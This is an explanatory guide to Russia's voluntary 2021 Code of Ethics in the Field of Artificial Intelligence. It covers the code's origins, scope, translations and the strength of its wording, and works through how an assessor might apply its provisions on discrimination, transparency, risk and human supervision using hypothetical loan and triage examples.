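# The Russian Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence (2021): what it says and how to apply it

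## What the code is, and how to tell whether it applies

The Code of Ethics in the Field of Artificial Intelligence is a voluntary set of ethical principles and rules of conduct for the people and organisations that build, supply, buy, run or regulate AI systems in Russia. Technology companies, universities and state bodies first signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021. It is soft law, meaning that signatories agree to follow it but no court or regulator enforces it. By April 2026 it had 1,294 signatories, according to the code's official site, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*. Russia has since adopted a binding AI law, in force from 1 September 2026, but officials still cite the code. Two weeks after the law took effect, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko quoted the code in a lecture on human responsibility for decisions, as RT reported in *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе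 этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

Before judging a developer or system against the code's principles, an assessor has to settle whether the code covers the case and how firm each provision is. Both questions take some care, partly because the text exists in three versions that differ slightly.

### Where it came from

The state called for a code, and an association of companies led the drafting. In October 2019 President Vladimir Putin approved a National AI Strategy to 2030 in *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy called for ethical standards alongside changes to the law, and warned that excessive regulation might slow the technology down. It also provided for an association to coordinate the companies and research organisations working on AI. A month later Putin suggested that companies and the professional community consider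 drawing up moral rules for dealings between humans and AI, according to TASS's *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*.

The Russian government then made ethical codes part of its regulatory policy. In August 2020 it approved the *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (2020), a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. The concept noted that Russia had no special legislation on AI. It reserved restrictive rules for uses with an objectively high risk of harm and favoured self-regulation elsewhere, including codes of ethical rules. Several of its ideas reappear in the code, including the human-oriented approach and matching measures to the level of risk.

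On 4 December 2020 Putin returned to the subject at a Sberbank conference. A summary of the speech in *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, mentions the risks of AI and the importance of a "moral-ethical code". The AI Alliance, whose members were Sber, Yandex, VK, MTS, Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, wrote a code in 2021. It worked with the government's Analytical Center and the Economic Development Ministry, and HSE University in Moscow also contributed experts. Public and expert discussions followed at the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament), the Civic Chamber and the non-profit organisation Digital Economy, according to the AI Alliance's announcement of the signing.

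Sources differ on how many experts were consulted. According to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics*, Chernyshenko cited more than 500 experts and more than 300 proposals on the wording. An AI Alliance slide presentation for prospective signatories gives a figure of more than 1,000 experts. The larger number may include everyone who attended a discussion and the smaller one only those who worked on the draft, but neither source explains its count. The figures also don't show whose proposals changed the text.

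The code was signed at the forum "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust". Besides the members of the AI Alliance, the first signatories included the telecoms company Rostelecom, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and the property platform Cian, according to TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia*. HSE University and several other universities and research institutes also signed. Ruslan Ibragimov, HSE's director of legal research, expected the provisions to become part of technical standards and law. Making them law would narrow the code's scope, because the code gives way to law.

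### How the text is laid out

The Russian original is *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*. The first English translation, the AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics*, appeared in October 2021 and keeps the references to Russia. The editors removed those references from the later international English edition, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code*, for signatories abroad. No version has a clause on which language prevails. Where the versions differ, the original is the safer guide for anyone whose work has a link to Russia.

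All three have the same structure. A preamble sets out the purpose and most of the scope. Section 1 sets out the principles in 23 provisions under six headings. Section 2 has nine provisions on application, which cover the legal basis, the terms, the definition of AI actors, and the arrangements for joining the code and carrying it out.

| Heading in Section I, in plain words | Provisions | Subjects |
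|---|---|---|
| 1. People's rights and interests come first | 1.1–1.5 | Human-centred approach, autonomy, obeying the law, discrimination, assessing risks and effects on people |
| 2. Those who create and use AI must recognise their responsibility | 2.1–2.9 | Proportion to risk, responsible attitude, precaution, harm, telling people they are dealing with AI, data security, information security, certification, self-improving systems |
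| 3. A human always answers for the consequences | 3.1–3.2 | Supervision, responsibility |
| 4. Use AI for its intended purpose and introduce it where it benefits people | 4.1–4.2 | Intended use, encouraging safe and ethical AI |
| 5. Developing the technology comes before competition | 5.1–5.3 | Fair comparisons, professional skills, cooperation between developers |
| 6. Be as open and truthful as possible about what AI can do and what it risks | 6.1–6.2 | Information for users, public awareness |

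The numbering starts again in Section 2, so a provision number alone can be ambiguous. Provision 1.3 of Section I sets out the duty to obey the law, while provision 1.3 of Section 2 defines AI actors.

### Rules for people and organisations

Most provisions in the code have "AI actors" as their grammatical subject and describe things that people and organisations do, such as assessing risks, informing users and keeping records. No provision describes how a model should answer a question or choose between conflicting instructions, so the code is not a list of values for training a model. According to the AI Alliance's presentation, the code "does not define the ethics of AI" but helps to organise relations between people and companies. *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Daws, 2026) reports that Microsoft AI's draft code, by contrast, contains constraints for model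 training and deployment.

Tests of a model's outputs are therefore only part of the evidence. They can help check for discrimination, for instance, but they cannot show whether the developer assessed the risks beforehand or whether a person was able to overrule the system. It still makes sense to ask whether a system meets the code, since provision 2.8 lets AI actors set up voluntary certification of AI technologies against it. But much of what a certifier would need to examine is the conduct of the people around the system.

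### Does the code cover the case?

**Civil use.** The preamble limits the code to AI systems used exclusively for civil purposes, with "not military" added in brackets. The test is how people use a system, so a developer's description of it as a civil product does not decide whether the code applies. The word "exclusively" is hard to apply to systems with both civil and military users. Read literally, it excludes a model that an army also uses, even when a hospital is running it. Applying the code to the hospital's use but not the army's seems closer to the purpose, but nothing in the text confirms that reading. Police use appears to be covered, because it is not military. The AI Alliance's presentation includes a law-enforcement system that led to wrong decisions about particular social groups among its examples of ethical problems.

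Whether the code applies also depends on whether the system counts as AI, a term the code does not define. Under provision 1.2 of Section 2, terms take their meaning from the laws, strategic planning documents and technical rules in force. In 2021 the relevant document was the Russian President's National AI Strategy, which defined AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm. Its results on specific tasks must also be at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. A fixed set of hand-written rules would probably not meet that definition. Because the code relies on documents in force, its meaning of "AI" can change without an amendment to the code.

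**Matters that the law leaves open.** The code covers ethical aspects of creating, introducing and using AI that Russian legislation or technical regulation does not already govern. An assessor has to check this issue by issue. For example, a medical system may be subject to detailed rules on patient data but no rules on telling patients that they are talking to a machine. The code would then apply only to that disclosure. Because the preamble refers to what is "currently" unregulated, new statutes, including the 2026 AI law, can narrow what the code covers.

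The Russian text is best read as covering relations between people that are not currently regulated by law, at every stage of an AI system's life cycle. The first English translation can mislead because its wording, "at all stages that are currently not regulated", suggests that the code stops applying to a whole stage of development once any law applies to that stage.

**An AI actor.** Provision 1.3 of Section 2 defines AI actors as persons, foreign ones included, who take part in the life cycle of an AI system, provided that this life cycle runs its course in Russia or concerns people who are in Russia. Supplying goods and services counts. The provision then gives a list, which is not exhaustive:

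- developers who create, train or test models and take responsibility for their design;
- customers who receive a product or service;
- suppliers of data and compilers of datasets;
- experts who measure or evaluate systems;
- manufacturers;
- lawful owners who use a system for practical tasks;
- operators who run it;
- people who take part in regulating AI, including those who draft technical standards;
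- anyone else whose actions could affect what a system does, or what people decide with its help.

That last item covers almost anyone involved with an AI system, so whether the code applies depends mostly on the link with Russia. A company with no Russian office is an AI actor if people in Kazan use its chatbot. On the natural reading, a laboratory in Novosibirsk that trains a model for a client abroad is also an AI actor, because part of the life cycle takes place in Russia. A foreign developer is not an AI actor if nobody in Russia uses its system or is affected by it.

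A company that never signed the code can still meet its definition of an AI actor, and an outsider can fairly measure that company's conduct against the code. But only signatories have agreed to follow it.

### The duty to obey Russian law

Provision 1.3 of Section I requires AI actors to know Russian legislation and comply with it in all areas of their activity and at all stages of creating, introducing and using AI. This includes the rules on their own legal liability, and the provision has no exceptions. "All areas" is not limited to AI, so on this wording a developer that broke labour law while building a harmless system would breach the code as well as the statute.

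Provision 1.3 seems to conflict with the preamble, which leaves matters already governed by law outside the code. The two are consistent if the law decides what a person has to do on such matters and provision 1.3 adds only that breaking the law is also an ethical failure. An assessor therefore checks legality first, then uses the other provisions for whatever the law leaves open. This matters considerably for foreign developers, because anyone who meets the definition of an AI actor takes on Russian law as part of the ethical standard.

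Two provisions of the code can conflict when a law itself restricts people's rights. Provision 1.1 makes human rights and freedoms the highest value, while provision 1.3 requires obedience to legislation without qualification. The code has no rule on which takes precedence, but an assessor can argue from the Constitution and the human-rights treaties that Russia has ratified, which section 2 lists among the documents the drafters took into account.

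### How firm each provision is

The Russian text has four main grades of wording: *dolzhny* ("must"), *sleduet* ("should"), *rekomenduetsya* ("it is recommended") and *mogut* ("may"). In Section I, the opening demand uses "must" in 13 provisions, "it is recommended" in eight, "should" in one (3.1, on human supervision) and "may" in one (2.8, on certification). All five provisions under headings 5 and 6 are recommendations, including those under the emphatic heading on maximum transparency.

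Some provisions contain both a duty and a recommendation. Under provision 1.4, AI actors must take measures to make sure that their algorithms and data do not deliberately discriminate, but they are only recommended to build tools that detect and prevent discrimination. Anyone who cites a provision as a duty should therefore check the verb in the sentence they are citing.

The English versions blur these grades. They often use "should" for the Russian "must", and the first translation sometimes uses it for a recommendation too.

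| Provision | Russian original | First English translation | International English edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, protecting human autonomy | must | should | should |
| 1.5, long-term monitoring of risks | recommended | should | encouraged |
| 3.1, human supervision | should | should | should |
| 4.1, use for the stated purpose | must | must | must |
| 5.1, fair comparison of systems | recommended | should | encouraged |

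In Russian, provision 5.1 recommends that developers use reliable, comparable information and uniform methods when they compare their systems, while provision 1.2 uses "must" for protecting human autonomy. The first English translation uses "should" in both, so a reader would naturally treat a selective benchmark comparison and a failure to protect human autonomy as equally serious breaches.

The international English edition is the more reliable of the two on this point. Throughout its Section I, "encouraged" corresponds to a Russian recommendation, and "should", when addressed to AI actors, corresponds to a Russian "must" everywhere except in 3.1. The code does not define its verbs, so how much weaker *sleduet* is than *dolzhny* is a matter of judgement. Even "must" does not create a legal obligation, because the preamble and the clause on joining both describe the code's contents as recommendations.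 The verbs' different strengths therefore indicate how much signatories can expect of one another.

### The edition for signatories abroad

The international English edition keeps all the headings and provisions but changes what several of them refer to. Provision 1.3 refers to "national legislation" instead of Russian law, and Section 2 refers to the national legislation of the AI actors, which for a signatory in Kenya would presumably mean Kenyan law. The edition drops the phrase "national priorities" from 2.1, on forecasting the effects of major decisions, and from 4.2, on encouraging safe and ethical AI. In 5.3, the aim is now to form an international school of AI development instead of a national one, and the investors whom developers should help to attract no longer have to be Russian.

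This edition also changes the code's scope. It defines AI actors without reference to Russia, covering anyone involved in the life cycle of an AI system anywhere. It excludes matters that international rules already govern, as well as those excluded because of national law. The definition of AI is harder to find because the edition refers the reader to "applicable international regulatory legal acts" without naming any, while the Russian original points to a definition in a specific decree.

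The Russian text names the AI Alliance as the body that runs the secretariat of the Commission, which admits signatories and keeps their register. The international edition leaves a blank line in place of the name, as does the AI Alliance's typeset version. The blank may be there for partners abroad to fill in, but as the text stands, a foreign signatory cannot learn from it who administers the code.

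## Judging a system on human values, discrimination and transparency

An assessment starts with provision 1.1, because the code calls its human-centred and humanistic approach the basic ethical principle and the central criterion for judging the conduct of AI actors. The provision also applies directly to technology, which is unusual in this code, so an assessor can use it to judge a product as well as the company behind it.

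### The central criterion

Provision 1.1 of the *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* combines two kinds of value. The individual one is that the human being, with his or her rights and freedoms, must count as the highest value in the development of AI. This closely follows Article 2 of the Russian Constitution, which also gives people and their rights and freedoms supreme value and makes the state responsible for protecting them. Under the code, companies and laboratories should do something similar. To decide which rights count, an assessor can therefore reasonably start with the constitutional ones, such as privacy, freedom of conscience and access to information.

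The other kind of value is largely collective. AI technologies must take account of moral, spiritual and cultural values, cultural and linguistic diversity, and the traditions of nations, peoples, and ethnic and social groups. The two kinds often don't conflict. For example, speech recognition that works in Tatar helps individual speakers and helps keep the language in use.

Suppose local religious leaders ask a recommendation service to hide material about leaving their faith from everyone in the region. This would set a people's traditions against freedom of conscience and access to information, and the code has no rule for ranking them. Its wording somewhat favours individual rights, which it calls the "highest" value, while traditions are among the values to take into account. Article 55 of the Constitution also favours rights, since it allows only a federal law to restrict them to protect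 morality, and only as far as necessary. A company's content policy is not a federal law, so unless a statute requires the service to hide the material, an assessor has good grounds to treat hiding it as a failure under 1.1 and to ask whether an optional filter would have met the leaders' concern.

Another approach comes from Ignatyev (2022), a researcher at MGIMO, the Russian Foreign Ministry's university. *AI Ethics in Focus on Interdisciplinary Research and Development of National Approaches* proposes handling conflicts between principles by looking at the circumstances of the case and assessing the potential harm to everyone involved. This would help in the example above, but the assessor would still have to decide how much weight to give an injury to a tradition.

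Traditional values may carry more weight in practice than the wording suggests. The AI Alliance has announced an advisory council on AI ethics that includes representatives of traditional religions. The 2026 AI law also requires "sovereign" and "national" models to comply with traditional spiritual and moral values, according to the law firm sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

Provision 1.1 sets a weak test for technology. AI technologies must "promote or not hinder" the realisation of human capabilities, so a parking app can pass without helping anyone develop, as long as it doesn't hinder them. However, the provision covers *all* human capabilities, so on a strict reading satellite navigation might fail because it weakens people's sense of direction. It seems best to use 1.1 for clear obstruction of a right or an ability, and to rely on the more specific provisions for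 everything else.

### Autonomy and cognitive abilities

Provision 1.2 requires AI actors to take the measures needed to preserve people's autonomy, free will, right to choose and intellectual abilities. While creating a system, they must forecast possible harm to the development of human cognitive abilities. They must not allow the development of systems intended to cause such harm.

To judge whether a system respects autonomy, an assessor can look at what its users can refuse or change. A default that nobody can switch off would count against the system. In the Alliance for AI's *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), members of the Commission say that users of recommendation services should be able to set their preferences and decline suggestions, and that developers should explain why the service is making a particular offer. (The Alliance for AI is also known in English as the AI Alliance.)

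The evidence that a forecast was made is a document written before the main design decisions. The duty to forecast falls mostly on developers, since a school that buys a finished product has no part in creating it.

The ban is much narrower than the duty to forecast. Suppose the developer of a homework assistant that writes whole essays correctly predicts that pupils who use it will write less well. The developer has then met the duty to forecast, and the ban does not apply because worse writing is a side effect, not the aim. An assessor would have to rely on the general duty to take necessary measures and argue, for instance, that the assistant should offer hints before complete answers. Whether such a measure is "necessary" is open to dispute.

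### What the code means by discrimination

Provision 1.4 first requires AI actors to verify that the algorithms, datasets and processing methods they use to group or classify people do not lead to deliberate discrimination. An actor that never checks therefore breaches the provision, even if its system is fair.

"Deliberate" has to refer to people, because an algorithm has no intentions in the relevant sense. The first translation describes algorithms that "do not intentionally discriminate", while the AI Alliance's international English edition is clearer and describes methods that "do not entail intentional discrimination". The assessor has to look for purpose in what people did, such as instructions to developers, the choice of inputs, or different thresholds for different groups.

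The recommendation to build detection tools also covers unintended discrimination, because it does not include the word "deliberate". The grounds of discrimination it lists are race, ethnicity, sex, political views, religious beliefs, age, social and economic status, and information about private life. Both English versions use "nationality" instead of "ethnicity", but the Russian phrase normally refers to ethnic origin, not citizenship. The list does not end with "or other grounds", and it leaves out disability and language.

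Finally, an exception in brackets covers rules that make a system work differently for different groups of users. If an AI actor has explicitly declared such rules, they cannot count as discrimination, even when the groups differ by a characteristic on the list. This makes sense for an age limit on a dating service, or for a health app with different normal ranges for men and women. But the actor does not have to give a reason, and the exception covers every characteristic on the list. Read literally, it would exempt a rental platform that openly turned away tenants of one ethnic group. The platform could still breach provision 1.1 and, where the law forbids such a rule, provision 1.3.

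### An example: a loan model

A hypothetical bank uses a model to decide on loans. The model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants under 60 (60%) and 300 of 1,000 applicants aged 60 or over (30%). Age is not among the model's inputs, and nobody at the bank intended the gap. The table compares this case with one in which the approval figures are the same but the bank declares that older applicants need a higher score.

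| Test | No declared rule, no intention | Declared age rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4, duty to check for deliberate discrimination | Met if the bank checked, breached if it never looked | The bracket exempts the rule |
| 1.4, recommended detection tools | A comparison of approval rates would reveal the gap | The tools would show the same gap, but the code would not call it discrimination |
| Test of outcomes (ratio of at least 0.8) | 30/60 = 0.5, fails | 30/60 = 0.5, fails |

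The outcome test in the last row is the US four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring. It compares the success rates of two groups and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the bank would have to approve 48% of the older applicants, or 480 people instead of 300. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination. The bank might show, for example, that the older applicants had asked for much larger loans relative to their income.

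Under the code, much depends on what the bank knows. If its managers have seen these figures and carry on without a good reason, it is harder to call the gap unintended. The code does not define "deliberate", so an assessor could argue this either way.

Oddly, the bank is safer under 1.4 once it declares the rule, even though it now treats older people worse on purpose. But the declaration has to be explicit, so a vague line about "individual criteria" would not be enough, and it has to match what the model does. The bracketed text also refers to groups of *users*, and the user of a scoring model is arguably the loan officer, in which case the exemption would not cover applicants.

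The two ways of judging the bank reflect different ideas of fairness. Ignatyev distinguishes individual fairness (treating everyone equally) from group fairness (outcomes that do not differ systematically between protected groups). The duty in 1.4 is closer to individual fairness, while the four-fifths rule measures a form of group fairness.

Unintended discrimination can do serious harm. The Alliance for AI's White Paper describes a 2019 audit of an American algorithm for predicting how much medical care patients would need. The researchers used the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, and found that Black patients tended to receive lower risk scores. The developers had treated past spending on care as a measure of need, although people with low incomes often spend less when they are just as ill. On these facts the developers would not have breached the ban on deliberate discrimination,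 because nobody had programmed a preference. The error was in the choice of what to predict, so the case also contradicts the White Paper's short answer on bias, which attributes the problem solely to training data.

In its advice, the Commission goes further than the code. It recommends auditing models for bias, for instance by testing how sensitive they are to particular inputs. It also says that credit scoring should not restrict particular groups' access to basic financial services. This standard concerns results, so the bank in the example might well fail it, with or without a declared rule.

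### Personal data

A single "must" governs all the demands in provision 2.6. AI actors must follow the law on personal data and protected secrets, as they mostly already have to. They must protect the personal data that they or their systems process to develop and improve AI. They must also develop and introduce "innovative" methods against unauthorised access. Taken literally, this would require every clinic to invent new security techniques, so it is more sensible to ask whether a clinic's protection is up to date.

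The last demand is more useful to an assessor. AI actors must use high-quality, representative datasets obtained lawfully and from reliable sources. The first English translation presents using such datasets as one way to protect personal data, but in the Russian text it is a separate demand.

This gives the assessor of the loan model a second thing to check. If the bank trained its model on very few older borrowers, it may have breached 2.6 even though nobody intended to discriminate. But representative data would not necessarily close the gap. If loan officers unfairly refused older people in the past, a model trained on an accurate record of those decisions may learn to do the same.

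The code does not explain what a dataset should represent or how to show that it does. The Alliance for AI's White Paper suggests some evidence to ask for: data suppliers should disclose where their data came from, how they collected it, and its known limitations and distortions. Customers should check that the data suits the task.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Provision 2.5 recommends that AI actors inform users in good faith that they are interacting with an AI system, when this affects human rights and critical areas of life. It also recommends letting users end the interaction. The Code does not define "critical areas", but medical care, hiring and lending seem to qualify. The first English translation has "their rights" instead of "human rights". This could include ordinary consumer rights, which would make the recommendation broader than it is in Russian.

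An applicant may be free to leave the bank's chatbot but still have no way to reach a person or apply by other means. The Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025), which is also advisory, recommends that financial firms tell clients when they are interacting with AI and give them the opportunity to refuse. It does not limit disclosure to critical matters.

The Commission's position, given on the AI Alliance's site for the code, is that telling people they are dealing with AI is desirable but should not be a universal requirement, because in many situations it is unjustified or the use of AI is already obvious. The Alliance for AI's White Paper gives online maps and smart speakers as examples, but it also says that a system should not tell users they are talking to a real person when they aren't, and should answer honestly if someone asks.

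Some of this advice is hard to reconcile with provision 2.5. The White Paper says that disclosure must be clear and obvious, but allows it to be made in a user agreement or privacy policy, which few people read. It also suggests that emphasising the use of AI may be undesirable in urgent services such as medical appointments, because patients might distrust the system and lose its benefit. Yet health is surely a critical area of life. The same chapter says that disclosure matters most where people trust AI least, and cites a 2024 Sberbank survey in which only 35% of respondents would trust AI to improve their mental and physical health. An assessor should give more weight to the code than to this exception.

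### Information about what a system can do

Three other provisions, all recommendations, concern information. Provision 5.1 recommends uniform methods for comparing systems. A developer that reports its own model's best score from ten attempts beside a rival's score from one has not followed this recommendation. An assessor can check by asking which test version, how many attempts and which tools each system was given.

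Provision 6.1 recommends giving users reliable information about a system, including its permissible uses, the most effective ways of using it, its harms and benefits, and its limitations. The Alliance for AI's White Paper gives an example of what can go wrong without this information. Developers made an X-ray system very sensitive so that it would not miss tumours, so it often raised false alarms. The system was supposed to save radiologists work, but nobody explained this to them, and they spent extra time looking for cancers they thought they had overlooked.

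Provision 6.1 covers only users. If the loan officer is the user of the scoring model, the bank can follow it fully without telling the applicant anything.

Provision 6.2 recommends raising public awareness of AI and its ethical use through publications, conferences and rules of conduct for users. It also aims to increase trust in AI. An advertising campaign might increase trust without making anyone better informed, so an assessor should look at what the public could learn from the awareness activities.

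### No duty to explain decisions

None of these provisions requires anyone to explain a system's decision. Provision 3.1, on human supervision, calls for transparency in the use of AI but does not mention reasons for decisions either. A rejected applicant might learn that the bank uses a model, and even how accurate the model is overall, but not why the bank rejected the application.

The Commission is doubtful about how much explanation is possible. According to the Alliance for AI's White Paper, people can understand and explain only primitive AI systems, which "do not work well". This is too sweeping, and the same chapter describes a system that could list the factors behind a recommended treatment. For credit scoring, the White Paper recommends mechanisms to explain the logic of decisions. It also treats the right to challenge a decision made with AI as fundamental, though not universal.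 Applicants can hardly use that right if they do not know why they were refused. The Bank of Russia's *Response to Consultation* mentions explaining the logic of credit scoring to customers as a way of widening access to finance.

The Commission has given more detailed guidance on disclosing how a system works in general. The Alliance for AI's *Transparency of artificial intelligence algorithms and information systems based on them* (2024) recommends that developers publish:

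- the goals of training, in simple language;
- the measure that training optimised, with formulas where needed;
- the training data and its known gaps;
- the learning algorithms and their known weaknesses;
- results on the developer's own tests, including the shares of false positives and false negatives;
- the kinds of case on which the system does better or worse than average.

The last two items would be particularly helpful in the loan example because they could show whether the model refuses good borrowers more often when they are older. However, a bank does not usually learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its error rates may be incomplete. Error rates and approval rates also measure different things, so the bank would need to publish both.

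The Commission considers it unethical to deliberately make it hard for consumers to identify flaws in the data or algorithms. The fuller Russian text, which the Commission issued in 2023 under the *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, adds that developers should not hide disappointing results on public datasets. It also recommends that, before a system reaches the market, they state which purposes it does not suit. But it describes all these measures as possible, not mandatory, and lets developers withhold information that would reveal a trade secret if they tell potential customers who ask. An assessor can use the list to measure how open a developer has been, but a missing item is not by itself a breach of the code.

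UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* is also non-binding, but it goes further than the code on both fairness and transparency. Member states adopted it in 2021, a month after the code was signed. It calls on AI actors to make all reasonable efforts to minimise discriminatory or biased outcomes, intended or not. It also says that people should know when a decision is based on AI and be able to ask for an explanation when their rights are at stake.

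## Judging risk, harm, human responsibility and strong AI

Under provision 2.1, the care an AI actor owes depends on how dangerous its system is. An assessor therefore has to judge the risk before deciding whether the actor has done enough to prevent harm and keep people in charge.

### How much risk, and how much care

Provision 2.1 of the *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* requires AI actors to base how much attention they give ethical questions, and what kind of action they take, on the risk to people and society. They must assess known and possible risks, considering how likely each threat is and how large it could become in the short and long term. A developer therefore can't leave a danger out of the assessment just because it has never happened or would take ten years to appear.

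Provision 1.5 describes the assessment in more detail but does not require it. It recommends that AI actors assess the social consequences for individuals, society and the state, and the effect on human rights, at different stages of a system's life, including when they compile datasets. It also recommends that they monitor risks over the long term and consider how the processes in a system's life cycle depend on one another. For example, if a hospital changes the form on which nurses record symptoms, a tool trained on the old form may start making mistakes.

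Provision 1.5 only recommends assessing risk, but a developer that never does so can't show that its care was proportionate, as 2.1 requires. For a system that could injure people, an assessor can reasonably treat a missing risk assessment as strong evidence of a breach of 2.1.

The code gives outside review even weaker support. For critical applications, "in special cases", it merely calls an assessment by a neutral third party or an authorised official body "welcome" (*privetstvuyetsya*). The assessment must not impair the system's operation or security, and must protect the developer's intellectual property and trade secrets. The code defines neither "critical" nor "special". A developer could cite trade secrets to keep reviewers out, although that excuse is weak if the reviewers offer to sign a confidentiality agreement.

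Provision 2.1 is stricter when a decision about using AI matters to society and the state. The decision must come with a scientifically sound, interdisciplinary forecast of the social and economic consequences and a study of possible changes in society's values and culture. A decision to put the same diagnostic system in every Russian hospital would presumably qualify. Training a large model would not trigger this duty by itself, because the Russian word means "use", although the first English translation, from the AI Alliance, has "development".

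### No scale for comparing risks

The code has no risk tiers, thresholds or formula, but 2.1 recommends developing a method for assessing risk. The Commission's regulations under the *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* set up a working group to develop one, but the group does not appear to have published it. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's site for the code listed the group without any documents, although it had documents for the groups on best practices and on how well signatories carry out the code. Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) does not include a risk-assessment method in its list of what the code has led to, though it does include guidelines on recommender systems and driverless transport and a separate ethics code for healthcare.

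Education has something closer to tiers. In November 2025 the Commission's education group issued an "ethical traffic light" to clarify parts of the *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*. It sorts uses of AI in education into red (prohibited), yellow (allowed with restrictions) and green (allowed), and a use's colour can change with the context. It does not help classify uses in hospitals or banks.

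Two hypothetical systems show what is missing. A shopping chatbot's bad advice is expected to cost its million users 1 million roubles in total, or 1 rouble each. A hospital triage tool, which sorts emergency patients by urgency, is expected to cause one death among 10,000 patients, a risk of 0.01% for each. The chatbot affects 100 times as many people, but the harm to each is trivial.

Most people would worry more about the triage tool, and provision 1.1 supports that view by making the human being the highest value. It is much harder to say how much more care the tool deserves. If the assessor counts a death as equal to a loss of 1 million roubles, the two expected harms are the same. At 100 million roubles, the tool's expected harm is 100 times as large. The code gives no figure, and nothing in it suggests that an assessor should put a price on a death.

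Even the triage tool alone is difficult to assess. One expected death could come from occasional separate errors or from a 1% chance of a software fault that would kill 100 people. Multiplying probability by scale gives the same result in both cases, but 2.1 only asks AI actors to consider both factors, so an assessor could give the rare disaster more weight.

The figure also depends on what the system is compared with. If nurses working without the tool would make two fatal errors per 10,000 patients, introducing it would save a life on balance. Provision 2.1 mentions only risks and leaves open whether benefits can offset them. An assessor should at least ask what comparison a developer's estimate uses.

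### Foreseeable harm and deliberate harm

Under provision 2.3, AI actors must take measures to prevent or limit the "morally unacceptable" consequences they can reasonably foresee from their activities. Because the test is what an actor *can* foresee, a developer that skipped the risk assessment can't excuse itself by saying it didn't foresee the danger. But the duty is fairly lenient in one respect, since the actor only has to limit the consequences, not prevent them.

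AI actors are to decide what is morally unacceptable by using the code's own provisions and the mechanisms in Section 2, which include ethics officers and the Commission. This is partly circular, but it gives an assessor something to look for. If a hospital expects its triage tool to miss some heart attacks, it should have a record of someone discussing whether the expected number of misses is acceptable and how to reduce it.

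Provision 2.4 contains two bans. The first says AI actors must not allow the use of AI for the purpose of harming human life or health, property or the environment. This resembles the National AI Strategy approved by the Russian President, which rules out using AI to intentionally harm people or organisations. The second ban is broader. In the AI Alliance's international English edition, it covers any use of a system "capable of purposefully causing harm", including its design, development and testing.

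Neither ban covers accidents. When a triage tool misjudges a patient, harm is not the purpose of the tool or of the people who built it, so the assessor has to go back to 2.3.

Dual-use systems are harder to judge. A program that finds security holes can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them. The ban on harmful purposes covers only the thief's use and the conduct of anyone who knowingly allows it. The ban on capable systems could also cover the bank's use, because "capable" in the Russian sentence describes the systems, not how people use them. Read literally, this ban might even cover a delivery drone, because someone could fly it into a crowd.

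It seems more sensible to apply the ban only to systems that people build or adapt to do harm. The code tells AI actors to encourage the development of safe AI, and its drafters can hardly have wanted to prohibit every tool that a criminal might misuse. Still, a strict assessor could reasonably reply that the drafters knew how to write a narrower rule, because provision 1.2 bans systems that purposefully *cause* cognitive harm and doesn't use the word "capable".

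The literal reading works worst for safety testing. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its model would help someone make a poison. It has to test the model to find out, and 1.5 recommends that it assess such risks. But the code has no exception for research, so if the model turns out to be able to help, the ban would cover the testing, including any later tests to confirm that a fix works.

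On the narrower reading, the laboratory can test its model because it did not build the model to do harm. It is less clear whether a laboratory can deliberately train a harmful model to study it. In both cases, an assessor can ask the laboratory for a written statement of purpose and check how it isolated the model and what it did with the results.

### Security and intended use

Under provision 2.7, AI actors must provide the "maximum possible" protection against unauthorised interference by third parties. The same provision sets a lower standard for security technologies, which need only be "adequate". Taken literally, "maximum possible" puts no limit on cost, so it makes sense to read the phrase together with 2.1 and expect more protection for the triage tool than for the shopping chatbot.

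The security measures must include internal mechanisms that protect the system and inform users and developers of any interference. An assessor could therefore ask the hospital to show what happens when someone tampers with the patient data entering the tool. The provision is less useful against insiders, because it refers to third parties. Provision 5.3 also recommends that developers tell one another about critical vulnerabilities to keep them from spreading.

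Provision 4.1 requires AI actors to use a system for its declared purpose, in the prescribed field and for the intended tasks. A hospital that used an adult triage tool on children would breach the provision, which has no exception for beneficial or emergency use, even if the results were good.

The code does not specify who declares the purpose. In practice it will usually be the developer, which gives developers some control over how 4.1 applies. If a developer describes its product as an assistant for any task, 4.1 forbids almost nothing. If the description is very narrow, users take the blame for most failures. An assessor should compare the declared purpose with how the developer advertises and sells the system.

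### Keeping people in charge

Provision 3.1 calls for comprehensive human supervision of every AI system, to an extent that depends on the system's purpose, but it uses "should", not "must". It gives two examples, recording significant human decisions or keeping logs of the system's operation, and the "or" means that a hospital could follow the provision by doing just one. An assessor investigating an error would want both, because the log shows what the tool recommended and the record of decisions shows whether the nurse followed it.

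People should also be able to cancel or prevent a system's socially and legally significant decisions and actions, where this is "reasonably applicable". This is fairly easy with the triage tool if the software lets a nurse move a patient up the queue and the nurse has time to do it. It is harder with an automatic emergency brake on a train, because waiting for a person's approval could make the train brake too late.

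In August 2022 Ludmila Bogatyreva, head of digital solutions at the agency Polylog, cited this phrase as an example of the code's vague wording. In TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*, she questioned the criteria for "reasonable applicability" and argued that the market needed clearer and more specific rules. The article includes no reply from the AI Alliance.

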